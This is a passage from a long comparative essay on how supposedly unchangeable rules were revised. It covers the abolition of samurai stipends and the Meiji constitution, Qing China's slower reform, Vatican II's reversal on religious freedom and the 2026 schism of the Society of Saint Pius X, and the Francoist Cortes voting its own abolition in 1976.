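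The terms were much better for holders of small stipends. *Samurai disestablished*, a study of the class after its abolition, reports that holders of stipends worth 1,000 yen a year or more received bonds worth between 5 and 7.5 years' income, paying 5 per cent interest. Smaller holders received up to fourteen years' income at up to 7 per cent. A bond worth five years' income at 5 per cent paid a quarter of the old stipend each year, while one worth fourteen years' income at 7 per cent paid 98 per cent of it. Basco and Tang calculate that the yearly cost to the state fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the exchange.

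The former lords did very well in practice, although on paper the rich lost most. Nakamura traces this to the settlement of 1869, in which the government set each lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue. Many lords had been spending less than that on their households, so their income often rose while their retainers' income fell. They entered the 1876 exchange with huge stipends and no domain to pay for, and many became investors. In 1877 they pooled their bonds to found the Fifteenth National Bank, which financed railways. A junior samurai who kept 98 per cent of a very small income was still poor, and inflation over the next few years reduced the value of his fixed interest.

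Lenders outside the samurai class also lost money. The domains owed Japanese lenders about 74 million yen. The government cancelled 39 million of this outright and converted much of the rest into bonds that traded far below face value. Nakamura estimates that the lenders in effect lost about 80 per cent of what they were owed, and big Osaka moneylenders went bankrupt one after another.

Yamada calls the government's policy toward the samurai "elite redeployment". An authoritarian reformer who takes away an elite's income risks revolt, but one who buys the elite off has no money left for reform. On this account, Japan's leaders found useful work for former samurai with skills or capital and let the others fail. Yamada cites an estimate that about 30 per cent of former samurai found places in the new state, where they initially held nearly 80 per cent of public jobs. Others opened schools or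 started businesses with government loans. In one survey of 342 such ventures, 46 per cent did well financially, 19 per cent did badly and the rest had mixed results. By another estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from government work or commerce.

Four major revolts broke out within a year of the exchange. In October 1876 about 200 men in Kumamoto, who still believed in expelling the barbarians, attacked the local garrison with swords because they regarded guns as foreign. The Satsuma rising of February 1877 was far more dangerous. More than 30,000 former samurai joined Saigō, the most admired soldier in the country, and marched on Kumamoto. A garrison of mostly conscripts held Kumamoto Castle for about seven weeks until relief arrived. The fighting lasted until September, when Saigō died with his last few hundred followers. The government borrowed 15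 million yen towards the cost from the Fifteenth National Bank, so the former lords helped to fund the war against samurai who had once served them.

Redeployment may well have worked, as Yamada infers from the fact that the great majority of samurai never joined any of these revolts. But old domain loyalties also divided the rebels, the government had better weapons, and it cut the land tax in 1877 to keep landlords from siding with the rebels. The figures don't show how much each of these factors mattered, and much of the business lending came only after the fighting ended. The policy also looks less like self-sacrifice because the leaders who made it were mostly low-ranking samurai who now had ministerial salaries. They abolished a hierarchy that had held them back, and other samurai bore most of the losses.

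### A restoration of what, exactly?

The coup leaders announced in January 1868 that they were restoring the rule of the legendary first emperor, Jimmu. They revived the name and some of the offices of a Council of State that dated from around 700. When they introduced conscription, they told the public that every man in ancient Japan had been a soldier, and that the samurai had emerged later and were idle and overbearing. Centralised rule through appointed governors was also a return to the ancient order.

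This was partly true, since Japan's early emperors had tried to govern through appointed officials. But Ma and Rubin note that the emperors had copied this system from Tang China, so the native tradition the reformers were restoring had itself come from abroad.

Ancient imperial rule was a convenient model because few people could dispute how it was interpreted. Emperors had lost most of their power by the late twelfth century, so no living official knew how imperial government had worked, and nobody drew an income from it. Some officials took the restoration literally and wanted a priest-emperor to rule in person, but they failed to persuade their colleagues. The others could use the old forms for whatever institutions they had seen in Prussia or France.

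The reformers defended abandoning expulsion in a similar way. They said its purpose had always been to keep Japan independent, which now required learning from the West. Western governments did give up their separate courts in Japan in 1899, which gave this argument some support. But the men who died at Sakai had taken the call to expel the barbarians literally.

### Why China revised later

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, faced the same Western navies earlier than Japan did, and lost the Opium War of 1839–42 to Britain. The dynasty then bought Western guns and built arsenals, under a formula that made Chinese learning the foundation and Western learning a practical tool. It left the Confucian civil-service examinations and the structure of government unchanged. This programme was also called a restoration, after the Tongzhi emperor. Unlike the Meiji Restoration, it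 sought to restore a working system, run by officials who owed their careers to it.

*The Ideological Roots of Institutional Change* (Iyigun and Rubin, 2017) offers a theory of why a society might cling to its ideology just when better methods appear. In its model, output depends on technology, institutions and ideology, meaning the shared rules people use to interpret the world. Improving any one of these makes improving the others more worthwhile. In any period, technology turns out better or worse than its average level G by an amount g, because nobody knows how well foreign methods will fit local habits. Parents decide how much to invest in giving their children a new outlook, and a ruler who wants tax revenue decides how much to spend on institutions.

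In Iyigun and Rubin's model, a new technology raises both the average payoff and the uncertainty around it. In one example, the average rises from 10 to 15. Parents double their investment in the new outlook if uncertainty rises by only 1, but invest nothing if it rises by 12. In the second case, ideology stays at 5 instead of climbing to 6.17, as it would have without the new technology, and the ruler lets institutions decay from 7.02 to 4.83. Parents and the ruler each hold back partly because they expect the other to. Iyigun and Rubin call this a "conservative revival" and find it in Qing China. They argue that Meiji Japan changed course because the West's advantage had become so large that it was no longer worth refusing.

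Ma and Rubin add political structure. They imagine a ruler who wants above all to feel secure and who faces a threat of severity *a*, between 0 and 1. The old ideology makes the threat look smaller than it is, and they represent this by squaring *a*. The ruler then adopts the new ideology only if

expected return from the new ideology ÷ return from the old one ≥ 1/*a*.

When *a* is 0.5, the new ideology has to promise twice the return of the old. When *a* is 0.9, about 11 per cent more is enough. Expected returns are lower when the new ideology comes from a very different culture, since outsiders can't tell which parts of it matter. (Meiji officials copied Western hairstyles as well as Western banks.)

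In China one ruler made this decision, while Japan had hundreds of lords, some much more exposed to Western ships than others. With more decision-makers, at least one is more likely to cross the threshold for change, and his neighbours can then copy a Japanese example, which is easier than copying a European one. Ma and Rubin (2024) keep this contrast central in their later version, *Ideology and economic change*, and argue that China changed course when Japan defeated it in 1894–95, a humiliation that no Confucian official could explain away.

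The timing supports that last point. Chinese translators produced 12 versions of Japanese works in the three centuries before 1894 and 958 in the decade after 1896. A diplomat had written a study of the Meiji reforms in 1887, and the officials who received it ignored it, but it later became a bestseller. The emperor backed a burst of reform in 1898, but conservatives around the Empress Dowager Cixi crushed it. The court later adopted much of the same programme and abolished the examinations in 1905, seven years before the dynasty fell.

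The models are weaker at explaining why Japan moved first. Nobody has measured how uncertain Western methods seemed in 1865, or how severe a threat felt in Beijing. These quantities are inferred from what each government did, then used to explain those same actions. British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860 and burned the emperor's Summer Palace, which seems at least as hard to explain away as the loss of some forts at Shimonoseki. If the Qing could explain away that defeat but not their defeat by Japan in 1895, the model needs a reason that doesn't come from hindsight. One plausible reason is that the Chinese had long looked down on Japan, but the equation doesn't include this.

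Iyigun and Rubin also assume away the possibility that powerful people blocked change to protect themselves, saying that others have covered it. But this assumption leaves out most of what happened to the samurai. It also fits poorly with their account of China, in which officials feared that Western institutions would undermine the bureaucracy.

Other differences between the two countries could also explain China's delay. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (2018), by Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, argues that foreign threats pushed a small state unambiguously towards centralising and modernising, but placed conflicting demands on a large one. Some estimates also suggest that the Tokugawa collected more than 15 per cent of national income in tax and the Qing no more than 2 per cent, though Ma and Rubin think the Japanese figure is too high. The comparison can show that ideology changed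 late in China and early in Japan, but with only two countries and at least four possible explanations, it can't show how much of China's delay was due to ideology.

Decentralisation helped Japan by giving the shogun's opponents their own armies and treasuries, which they used to replace him. It did not help by letting the domains persuade him, since he had accepted foreign trade before they did. In China, the emperor could dismiss provincial governors at will, so reformers had nobody comparable to turn to.

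### What the new regime made untouchable

Itō, the former arsonist, led the drafting of the constitution. He had spent more than a year in Europe, mainly studying with German and Austrian jurists. A German adviser, Hermann Roesler, helped with the text. The emperor promulgated it on 11 February 1889, the official anniversary of Jimmu's accession, and called it an "immutable fundamental law". It gave Japan an elected lower house and a list of rights that parliament could limit by statute.

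The constitution's third article declared the emperor "sacred and inviolable". This wording also had a European precedent, since the French charter of 1814 used almost the same words for Louis XVIII. In Japan the phrase rested on the claim that the emperor was descended from the gods, which schools taught as fact. Only the emperor could propose an amendment. The country's leaders had revolted in the name of a powerless emperor and then decided for themselves what he wanted. With these provisions, they in effect put that arrangement beyond legal challenge.

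They treated the armed forces in the same way. In December 1878, after the Satsuma Rebellion and a mutiny in the Imperial Guard, the army acquired a General Staff that reported directly to the emperor. The constitution later gave him supreme command, which the services took to mean that the cabinet had no say in operations. From 1900 only serving generals and admirals could become army and navy ministers, so either service could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. The army did this in 1912, when the cabinet would not pay for two new divisions. After protests in parliament, the government loosened the rule the next year, but the services got it restored in 1936.

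For a generation the system worked tolerably because the same few veterans of 1868 dominated both the civilian government and the army, and could settle disputes in private. They set up nothing to do this after they were gone. In September 1931 officers stationed in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and began conquering the region without the cabinet's approval, and the cabinet could not stop them.

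For a time, the constitution could still be reinterpreted. Minobe Tatsukichi, a law professor in Tokyo, had taught since before the First World War that sovereignty belonged to the state and that the emperor was one of its organs, bound by the constitution. Many officials and judges learned their law from his books. In 1935 soldiers and nationalist politicians denounced the theory as an insult to the throne. The government banned three of the books, Minobe resigned from the upper house, and the cabinet formally declared that sovereignty lay with the emperor. The text itself went unamended until 1946, when parliament, under American occupation, used the amendment procedure in the 1889 constitution to replace the whole document.

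## The Second Vatican Council: changing a teaching that was said not to change

The Catholic Church treated John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit theologian, more gently than Japan's old regime treated Minobe, whose books it banned and whose theory it never returned to. In 1955 Murray's superiors told him to stop writing about church and state. Ten years later the Second Vatican Council adopted a declaration on religious freedom, and Murray was its main drafter.

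The bishops changed the teaching at the Second Vatican Council, which met in Rome each autumn from 1962 to 1965. A pope had issued the best-known statement of the teaching a century earlier, but the teaching itself was much older, and many Catholics thought the question was settled.

### What Pius IX condemned and what the bishops taught

In December 1864 Pope Pius IX listed eighty modern errors in *The Papal Syllabus of Errors*. Each item is a proposition that Catholics must reject, so readers have to negate it to find the Church's own view. Five of the items directly concern religious freedom. The right-hand column gives what the Second Vatican Council taught on the same points in *Dignitatis Humanae*, its 1965 declaration.

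| Proposition condemned in 1864 | Teaching of 1965 |
|---|---|
| 15. Everyone is free to embrace and profess the religion that reason leads him to think true | Everyone has a moral duty to seek the truth and hold to it, but nobody may use force to make him |
| 24. The Church has no power to use force | Faith is free by nature, so people should exclude every kind of coercion from religious matters |
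| 77. It is no longer expedient for Catholicism to be the state's only religion, with all other worship excluded | A state may give one religion special recognition, but must then protect the freedom of all the others |
| 78. Some Catholic countries have wisely let immigrants worship publicly in their own way | Everyone has a right to worship in public, and governments must protect it |
| 79. It is false that freedom of worship and opinion corrupts morals and spreads religious indifference | Society should leave people as much freedom as possible and restrict it only where necessary |

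Proposition 15 conflicts with the 1965 text less than it seems to. Pius was denying that people may choose whatever religion they like with a clear conscience, and the bishops of 1965 denied that too. Propositions 77 and 78 are much harder to reconcile with the later text. In 1864 Pius condemned the view that a Catholic country was wise to let Protestant settlers hold public services, but in 1965 the bishops taught that a Catholic government was wrong to stop them.

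Defenders of continuity point out that each item refers back to a speech or letter about a particular dispute. Proposition 77 comes from an 1855 speech about Spain, and proposition 78 from an 1852 speech about New Granada, now Colombia. The list's authority is also uncertain. According to the encyclopedia article *Syllabus of Errors*, a commission compiled it from the pope's earlier statements, and Pius did not sign it. Philip Schaff, a Protestant historian who published an edition of the text, thought Catholics must now regard it as "infallible and irreformable". John Henry Newman, an English convert to Catholicism, insisted in 1875 that it had no dogmatic force.

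Catholics had been softening their interpretation of the list almost since it appeared. In 1865 Félix Dupanloup, the bishop of Orléans, argued that the pope had described an ideal Catholic society, and that Catholics could accept religious freedom in real, divided societies. By the 1950s the standard teaching was that a Catholic state should restrict public worship by other faiths if it could do so without causing greater harm, but that where Catholics were a minority, they should ask for religious freedom. Protestants noticed that this favoured Catholics in both situations.

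The bishops gave up this double standard. On the older view, a ruler could tolerate false worship to avoid something worse, but the worshipper had no right to be left alone. The bishops declared that he had this right because of his dignity as a person, whether or not his beliefs were true. They added that people keep the right even if they neglect their duty to look for the truth. A government could limit the exercise of this right only under fixed legal rules, to protect other people's rights, public peace and public morality.

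The bishops kept the teaching that individuals and societies have a duty towards the one true Church. They conceded that Christians had at times acted in ways "hardly in accord with the spirit of the Gospel", but maintained that the doctrine against forcing anyone into the faith "has always stood firm". That may be true of the conversion of unbelievers, but it is much less true of the treatment of heretics, since Pope Leo X in 1520 condemned Martin Luther's claim that burning them was against the will of the Spirit. The bishops blamed Christians' conduct rather than the doctrine, much as China's leaders would later define Mao Zedong Thought to exclude Mao's mistakes.

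### How the bishops discovered their majority

John XXIII was 76 when the cardinals elected him pope in 1958, and many expected him to be a caretaker. Within three months he had announced a council, only the second since 1563, although no crisis forced him to. He wanted to update how the Church presented its faith and to improve relations with other Christians.

Preparations took more than three years, and officials who disliked the idea of change controlled most of them. According to *How Culture Mattered at Vatican II* (Wilde, 2004), John asked church leaders to send in their concerns, which committees then turned into draft texts. Members of the Curia, the Vatican offices that govern the worldwide Church, and their allies filled these committees. They wrote drafts that restated existing doctrine and condemned people who had questioned it. Even powerful bishops later told an interviewer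 that they had expected the council to "rubber-stamp" the Curia's views.

On 13 October 1962, the council's first working day, the bishops were supposed to elect the commissions that would revise the drafts. They had in front of them the names of the men who had served on the preparatory committees. Cardinal Achille Liénart of Lille asked for time to get to know other candidates, Cardinal Josef Frings of Cologne supported him, and the meeting broke up within the hour. *Beyond Collegiality* recounts that the national and regional conferences of bishops had originally been told not to meet in Rome. The delay led them to meet to propose names, and they remained an important force for the rest of the council.

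The decisive test was a draft on the sources of revelation, from a commission under Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, head of the Holy Office, the Vatican department that enforced doctrine. On 20 November the bishops voted on whether to stop discussing it. The council's rules required a two-thirds majority, and the organisers worded the question so that the draft's critics needed that majority. The critics got 62 per cent, 1,368 votes to 822, and fell about a hundred votes short. If the organisers had asked whether to accept the draft, its supporters would have fallen far short of two-thirds.

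The two-thirds rule, which usually protects settled teaching from a narrow majority, here protected a draft that most of the voters disliked, only because the Curia had written it first. John XXIII overrode the result the next day by withdrawing the draft and giving it to a new commission, which Ottaviani had to share with Cardinal Augustin Bea, the head of the Vatican's office for Christian unity. The rewritten text passed in 1965 by 2,344 votes to 6.

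The bishops learned that the Curia's supporters were a minority only after a few weeks together at the Council and one count of votes. They could not have known this at home, where each had dealt with the Curia mainly by letter. Wilde notes that their replies to John's request for their concerns were far from candid.

### Why the reformers organised better

Wilde studied what happened next by comparing two informal groups of activist bishops. She used both groups' minutes and letters, and transcripts of interviews that another sociologist, Rocco Caporale, held with 80 of the council's leaders. She also obtained the Vatican archive's records of how individual bishops voted on ten of the most disputed reforms, and analysed three of those reforms in the article.

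The reformers met every week at a Roman hotel, the Domus Mariae. The group had 22 regular members, most of them linked to a bishops' conference. They agreed on a recommendation, took it to their conferences and returned with objections. Wilde estimates that they could reach about 1,800 bishops in a week. A final text needed about 1,500 votes to pass. The American bishops received a weekly report with advice on how to vote. During the council, the number of conferences that met regularly rose from about forty to more than seventy.

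The conservatives' International Group of Fathers had 10 to 16 core members, including the French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, and had close allies in the Curia. But it did not mobilise until after the second of the council's four sessions, according to America Magazine's *Vatican II*, a review of Wilde's later book.

Wilde traces the difference to the two groups' beliefs about authority. The reformers believed in collegiality, the doctrine that the bishops acting together hold supreme authority in the Church, so they saw building consensus as almost a religious duty. Conservatives thought the doctrine threatened the pope. One of their theologians called it "deadly" to him, and Cardinal Giuseppe Siri of Genoa told Caporale that after the first votes on the subject he felt like tearing up his punch-card ballot in the moderators' faces. Conservatives could therefore hardly work through bishops'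 conferences, the best means of reaching the voters, and Italy's bishops had never held a conference meeting until the pope made them.

There is good evidence that bishops changed their minds during the council. The reformers won the first vote on how to treat the Virgin Mary by 40 votes out of some 2,200. By the final vote on that subject, two-thirds of their opponents had switched sides.

It is less clear that the organisation caused the reforms. Wilde calls it one piece of the puzzle and grants that Caporale interviewed too many progressive leaders. With only two groups to compare, she can't easily rule out that the conservatives organised badly because they had fewer sympathisers. Much of the majority must have existed already, because the reformers' group was only a few weeks old when 62 per cent of the bishops voted against Ottaviani's draft. Penn Sociology's *Vatican II*, a summary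 of her later book, gives other causes, including the Church's decline in Latin America and its competition with Protestants. The weekly meetings probably did more to turn a loose majority into the lopsided final votes than to create that majority.

### Murray's return

In the 1940s and early 1950s, Murray had argued that the nineteenth-century popes were condemning European governments that claimed authority over the Church. The American constitution gave the government no such authority. He called its clauses on religion "articles of peace", practical rules that let people of different faiths live together, and said Catholics could accept them without agreeing that all religions were equally true. He also held that a government is not competent to judge religious truth. If so, Catholics should support religious freedom on principle, even where they were powerful enough not to need it.

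Ottaviani publicly defended the opposite view in 1953. Two years later Jesuit censors in Rome rejected one of Murray's articles, and his superiors advised him to drop the subject. He obeyed, and by one account returned his books on church and state to the library. But he kept his teaching post and the editorship of a leading theological journal, and *Time* put him on its cover in 1960 for his essays on American democracy.

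He was absent from the council's first session. In 1963 Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York, a conservative on most questions, got him appointed as an official expert. Spellman and his colleagues wanted a clear statement on religious freedom because American Protestants had long suspected that Catholics would abolish it if they ever became a majority. John F. Kennedy had been forced to answer that charge while running for president.

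According to *Declaration on Religious Liberty*, an early annotated edition (Murray and Graham, 1966), the bishops received the first draft from Bea's office on 19 November 1963. Murray became the main author of the later versions. In November 1964 opponents won a postponement by arguing that the bishops needed more time to study a heavily rewritten text. Hundreds of bishops petitioned Paul VI, who had succeeded John the year before, to overrule the delay. He refused, but promised to put the subject first at the next session.

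Some of the most effective support came from communist countries. Cardinal Josef Beran of Prague, a former prisoner of both the Nazis and the communists, told the council in September 1965 that Czech Catholics were still suffering for the burning of the reformer Jan Hus in 1415 and the forced conversions of the seventeenth century. Self-interest was another argument, since the Church could not convincingly demand freedom in Poland while opposing it in Spain.

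In the preliminary vote that September, 224 bishops opposed the draft. The final vote on 7 December was 2,308 to 70 in favor. Persuasion and further amendments explain part of the drop in opposition, but Paul was also going to promulgate the text at the same ceremony, and some opponents presumably didn't want to vote against the pope.

The bishops could adopt a carefully argued alternative at short notice because Murray's superiors, though they had stopped him publishing it, had not expelled him or made him recant. Adopting one would be harder under the scheme MacAskill describes, in which a single AI system settles what a constitution means. Murray was also lucky that the council came in his lifetime. The French theologians Yves Congar and Henri de Lubac, whom Church authorities had disciplined in the same years, became experts at the council too, but Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, another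 Jesuit under restrictions, died in 1955, before it opened, with his main works unpublished.

### A smaller doctrinal change with large effects

In *Nostra Aetate*, their declaration on other religions, the bishops changed what Catholics said about Jews. For centuries preachers had blamed the Jewish people as a whole for the death of Jesus. The French historian Jules Isaac, whose wife and daughter the Nazis had murdered, asked John XXIII in 1960 to correct this teaching. In October 1965 the bishops voted 2,221 to 88 for a text stating that Jesus's death could not be blamed on all the Jews of his time, or on any Jews of the present day. They also told Catholics not to present Jews as rejected or cursed by God.

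In one respect, this teaching was easier to change than the one on religious freedom. The belief that Jews were collectively guilty of Christ's death was very old and widespread, but no pope had formally condemned its denial, so the bishops could repudiate the belief without explaining away an earlier condemnation.

### Development, reform or rupture

Most defenders of *Dignitatis Humanae* have borrowed from Newman. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*, which he wrote in 1845 while converting to Catholicism, he argued that a living idea develops over time as later believers see implications that earlier ones missed. He proposed seven tests for telling true development from corruption. For example, a true development keeps the same principles, follows logically from what came before, and preserves earlier gains instead of reversing them. Pope Leo XIV declared Newman a Doctor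 of the Church, one of its most authoritative teachers, in November 2025.

The declaration does well on Newman's tests if the fundamental teaching was that faith must be free, since the bishops reasoned from the free act of believing to immunity from every kind of pressure. It does badly if the fundamental teaching was that a Catholic ruler should protect his subjects from error, because the bishops condemned what had been the ruler's duty. Someone has to choose which teaching was fundamental before applying the tests, so they can't be used to settle that question. Murray himself wrote after the council that theologians still had to explain how the teaching of 1864 had become that of 1965.

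John Noonan, an American federal judge and historian, thought the search for an unbroken line of teaching was a mistake. He grouped religious freedom with other moral teachings that had changed. Popes and theologians had once condemned all profit on a loan, accepted slavery under certain conditions, and told rulers to punish heretics. The Church later allowed ordinary interest and condemned both slavery and religious persecution. Noonan argued that in each case Catholics had dropped a principle their predecessors treated as decisive, such as the rule that error has no rights. He regarded this as healthy when it led people to a deeper love of God and neighbour. Few Church officials have wanted to describe the changes this way, probably because people would then ask which teaching will change next.

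In his 2005 address, Benedict XVI tried to avoid that question by distinguishing permanent principles from changeable decisions. He called the right way of reading the council a "hermeneutic of reform", an interpretation that combines continuity and discontinuity at different levels. On his account, the nineteenth-century popes had opposed a liberalism that defended religious freedom on the grounds that nobody can know the truth about God. The Church still rejects that idea, but it supports religious freedom because people can accept the truth only through conviction. Benedict also presented the change as a recovery of something older, citing the early martyrs who died because they would not worship the emperor. His argument is a good answer to proposition 15 but works less well for proposition 78, which merely approved of letting immigrants worship in public and made no claim about whether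 religious truth is knowable.

The British philosopher Thomas Pink reads the change more narrowly. He argues that only the Church ever had authority to coerce people in matters of religion, and that Catholic states had acted as its agents. In his view, the bishops withdrew the states' authorization in 1965, which changed policy but not doctrine, so a future pope could presumably act on the old doctrine again. Pink's reading explains how the Church can still impose penalties on its own members. But the bishops grounded immunity from religious coercion in human nature and said it applied against "any human power", which is strange wording for a policy that the Church could withdraw.

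Lefebvre agreed with Noonan that the teaching had changed but drew the opposite conclusion, that the council was wrong. Popes had repeatedly condemned the right that the bishops now proclaimed, and he reasoned that the Church's constant teaching could not be wrong. In 1985 he sent the Vatican 39 questions on religious freedom, and he was not satisfied with the answers.

### Lefebvre's society in 2026

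Lefebvre had founded the Society of Saint Pius X in 1970 to train priests in the old ways. In 1988 he consecrated four bishops without John Paul II's permission, and the Vatican excommunicated all five men. Later popes tried to win the society back. Benedict lifted the four bishops' excommunications in 2009, and Pope Francis authorized the society's priests to hear confessions and officiate at marriages.

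That effort collapsed in 2026. In June the society published a profession of faith that counted religious freedom among the "modern errors", according to *SSPX stands firm against Vatican II in open letter to Pope Leo* (Arocho Esteves, 2026). On 1 July it consecrated four more bishops at its seminary in Écône, Switzerland, although Pope Leo XIV had asked it to wait. The next day the Vatican declared the society in schism and excommunicated the bishops, according to *Vatican declares Society of St. Pius X in schism, excommunicates bishops* (ABC News, 2026). The response also covered the society's 751 priests and any lay people who formally adhere to it. These numbers are small for a church of 1.4 billion, but they have grown since the first break.

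The society had argued that an emergency in the Church justified the consecrations. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Gravis vulneris* (2026), published on 1 December, rejects that argument and connects the schism to the society's refusal to accept the council. It also repeats John Paul II's judgment that Lefebvre's followers had an incomplete and contradictory idea of tradition, and says they forget that the Church's understanding of unchanging truths keeps growing. On 3 December, the society refused to accept the Vatican's ruling that its priests can no longer validly hear confessions or preside at marriages, according to Catholic World Report's *SSPX refuses to recognize Pope Leo XIV ruling* (2026).

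The Vatican has thus excommunicated priests whose view of religious freedom is close to that of Pius IX. The penalties followed the consecration of bishops against the pope's orders, and Francis had made concessions to the same priests when they held the same opinions, so their view alone does not explain the excommunications. Still, Arocho Esteves (2026), in *SSPX doubles down on defiance of Vatican II in open letter*, quotes Leo as saying the society's members reject "certain fundamental elements of the Church", beginning with points from the council. Sixty years after the vote, a pope was describing the revision as part of what Catholics have to accept.

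### Contraception: the decision Paul VI kept for himself

Wilde found that Paul VI removed only two subjects from the council's agenda, priestly celibacy and birth control. He left birth control to a commission. John XXIII had created it in 1963, and Paul enlarged it to about seventy people, including married couples. In 1966 its theologians voted 15 to 4 that contraception was not wrong in itself. A final panel of cardinals and bishops agreed by 9 to 3, with 3 abstentions.

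The minority objected mainly to what a change would imply about the past. Anglican bishops had cautiously accepted contraception in 1930, and Pope Pius XI had condemned it a few months later. If the Church now permitted contraception, the minority argued, Catholics would have to admit that the Holy Spirit had been guiding the Protestants. Paul upheld the ban in his encyclical *Humanae Vitae* in July 1968. He noted that the commission had not been unanimous and said that some of its reasoning departed from the Church's constant teaching.

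On both questions most of the people consulted wanted change, and the same pope made the final decision. One difference was the procedure. The commission could only advise, and it did so in private until someone leaked its papers in 1967. To block religious freedom, Paul would have had to defy some two thousand bishops who had already voted in public view. Wilde thinks Paul might have intervened in the council more often if he had not feared damaging it and his own authority.

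Admitting error on contraception would also have affected more people. By 1965 few governments still enforced the old teaching on religious freedom, so giving it up disturbed few people's lives. But millions of Catholic couples had obeyed the ban on contraception, or confessed to breaking it, because their priests told them to. Two decisions aren't enough to show whether the procedure or the subject mattered more. No later pope has lifted the ban, though surveys have long found that most American Catholics disregard it.

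## Spain after Franco: a parliament that voted to abolish itself

Francisco Franco's heirs had sworn to uphold the "permanent and unalterable" Principles of 1958. These were the creed of his National Movement, the only legal party, which he had built around the fascist Falange during the civil war of 1936–39. The Principles were a plainer obstacle than the papal statements that the bishops in Rome had to reconcile with their vote, because Catholics could dispute the authority of those statements.

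Franco also chose his successor in 1969. This was Juan Carlos de Borbón, a grandson of Spain's last king, and Juan Carlos swore loyalty to the Principles. In a broadcast that December Franco said everything was "tied up and well tied up". *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* (Sánchez Navarro, 1990) places the phrase in Franco's will instead. Franco died on 20 November 1975. In the will, which his prime minister read out on television, he asked Spaniards to be as loyal to the new king as they had been to him.

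Two days before the first anniversary of his death, Franco's parliament, the Cortes, passed a bill that would abolish it.

### The way around the 1958 law

Instead of a single constitution, Spain under Franco had a set of Fundamental Laws dating from 1938 to 1967. One of them, the 1947 Law of Succession, set the procedure for amending or repealing them in Article 10. It required the votes of two-thirds of the members present and a majority of the whole chamber, followed by a referendum. The article covered the Fundamental Laws then in force and any later given the same rank. The 1958 law setting out the Principles was fundamental by its own terms, so a lawyer could argue that Article 10 covered it too, including its clause on permanence. Franco had declared void any law that infringed the Principles, but he had never written that they outranked the amending procedure.

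On 17 November 1975, three days before Franco died, his own Supreme Court called the Fundamental Laws the product of an "open process" and said that Article 10 allowed new laws to modify, replace and even repeal them. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez (2023) quote the judgment in *Funcionarios y procuradores en Cortes ante la reforma política de 1976*. The case was one of many about free expression, and the court did not publish the judgment. The cabinet knew of it, and Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez think the reformers very probably did too. If so, the strategy was not entirely the idea of Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, the king's former law tutor and the president of the Cortes, who usually gets the credit.

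The strategy was to go "from law to law", making each change by the procedure already in force. Officials and soldiers who had sworn to obey the law would then never have to choose between rival sets of rules.

### Arias fails and Suárez takes over

Carlos Arias Navarro, Franco's last prime minister, stayed on under the king. His interior minister, Manuel Fraga, wanted to change the system gradually through separate laws. On 25 May 1976 the Cortes passed a law on public meetings with only four votes against. On 9 June it passed another that allowed political associations, which in practice meant parties. But the Penal Code still made it a crime to belong to a party, and that afternoon the government, fearing defeat, sent its bill to change the code back to committee. Party membership therefore remained a crime for some weeks after the Cortes had voted to allow parties.

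Arias refused to meet even moderate opponents. When a colleague suggested that he meet José María Gil-Robles, a veteran Christian Democrat, Arias replied that Franco would not have done so. In April *Newsweek* reported that the king thought Arias an "unmitigated disaster", and on 1 July the king asked him to resign.

Juan Carlos could appoint a successor only from a list of three names drawn up by the Council of the Realm, a body full of hardliners. Fernández-Miranda, who chaired it, steered its members into including Adolfo Suárez, the 43-year-old minister in charge of the Movement. Suárez received 12 of the 16 votes, the fewest of the three. The king chose him, to general dismay. Sánchez-Cuenca (2012) argues in *El cambio político en la transición española* that the surprise was useful because it made Suárez clearly the king's own choice, so members of parliament who opposed him would be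 opposing the king, whom Franco had told them to follow.

Little in Suárez's record suggested that he was a democrat. That spring he had warned that changing the philosophy of the Fundamental Laws might amount to a break with the regime. He had also objected to a paragraph in Fraga's plans that might have let the Communist Party take part indirectly in a referendum campaign, saying this was a limit the government could not cross. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez suggest, only as a hypothesis, that he was delaying other people's reforms until he could run his own.

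### One short bill

Suárez commissioned four drafts over the summer and then turned to Fernández-Miranda, who delivered a fifth on 23 August. The resulting bill had only five articles. It based the law on the sovereign will of the people and created a Congress of 350 deputies elected by universal suffrage and a mostly elected Senate. A cabinet committee removed the Senate seats that Fernández-Miranda had reserved for professional bodies. It also changed the title from "Law of Political Reform" to "Law for Political Reform" to signal that larger changes would follow.

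The most important article made those changes easier. Under Franco's rules, reformers needed two-thirds of the Cortes. Once they had won that vote, the new parliament could amend the constitution by an absolute majority in each house, followed by a referendum. This easier procedure lasted about two years. The 1978 constitution then made its most protected parts harder to change, requiring a two-thirds vote in both houses, a general election, another two-thirds vote and a referendum.

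Suárez presented the plan to the military commanders on 8 September and was deliberately vague about the Communist Party. Most of the commanders accepted the plan and asked only for guarantees of Spanish unity. Two weeks later General Fernando de Santiago, the deputy prime minister, resigned because he thought the reform went too far, and Suárez replaced him with Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, a reform-minded general.

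The National Council of the Movement, which had stalled Arias's plan, could only advise. It voted 80 to 13 for a report that would have gutted the bill, in particular by deleting the word "sovereign" and barring any amendment to the monarchy or the unity of Spain. Suárez dropped a preamble that the councillors disliked, ignored nearly all their other objections and sent the bill to the Cortes.

### Blas Piñar's objection

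The debate opened on 16 November. The Cortes Españolas' *Diario de las Sesiones del Pleno* (1976) records that eight new members, including Gutiérrez Mellado, first swore fidelity to the Principles of the National Movement. The chamber then took up a bill to replace the system that those Principles described.

Blas Piñar, a far-right leader, asked the members to send the bill back. He accepted that they could amend the other Fundamental Laws, but held that the Principles were the foundation of those laws. He could cite Franco, who had said that the 1958 law had a "singularity". Piñar did not oppose all reform. He said that Teresa of Ávila had reformed the Carmelite order by returning to its founding rule, whereas Luther had ended up founding another church, and he thought this bill resembled Luther's reform.

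He also appealed to the members' consciences, arguing that because they had called on God to witness their oath, only people who had never sworn it could honestly repeal the Principles. Finally, he pointed out that the National Council had to check bills against the Principles before a referendum, and asked what the councillors would check a bill against if the Principles themselves could change.

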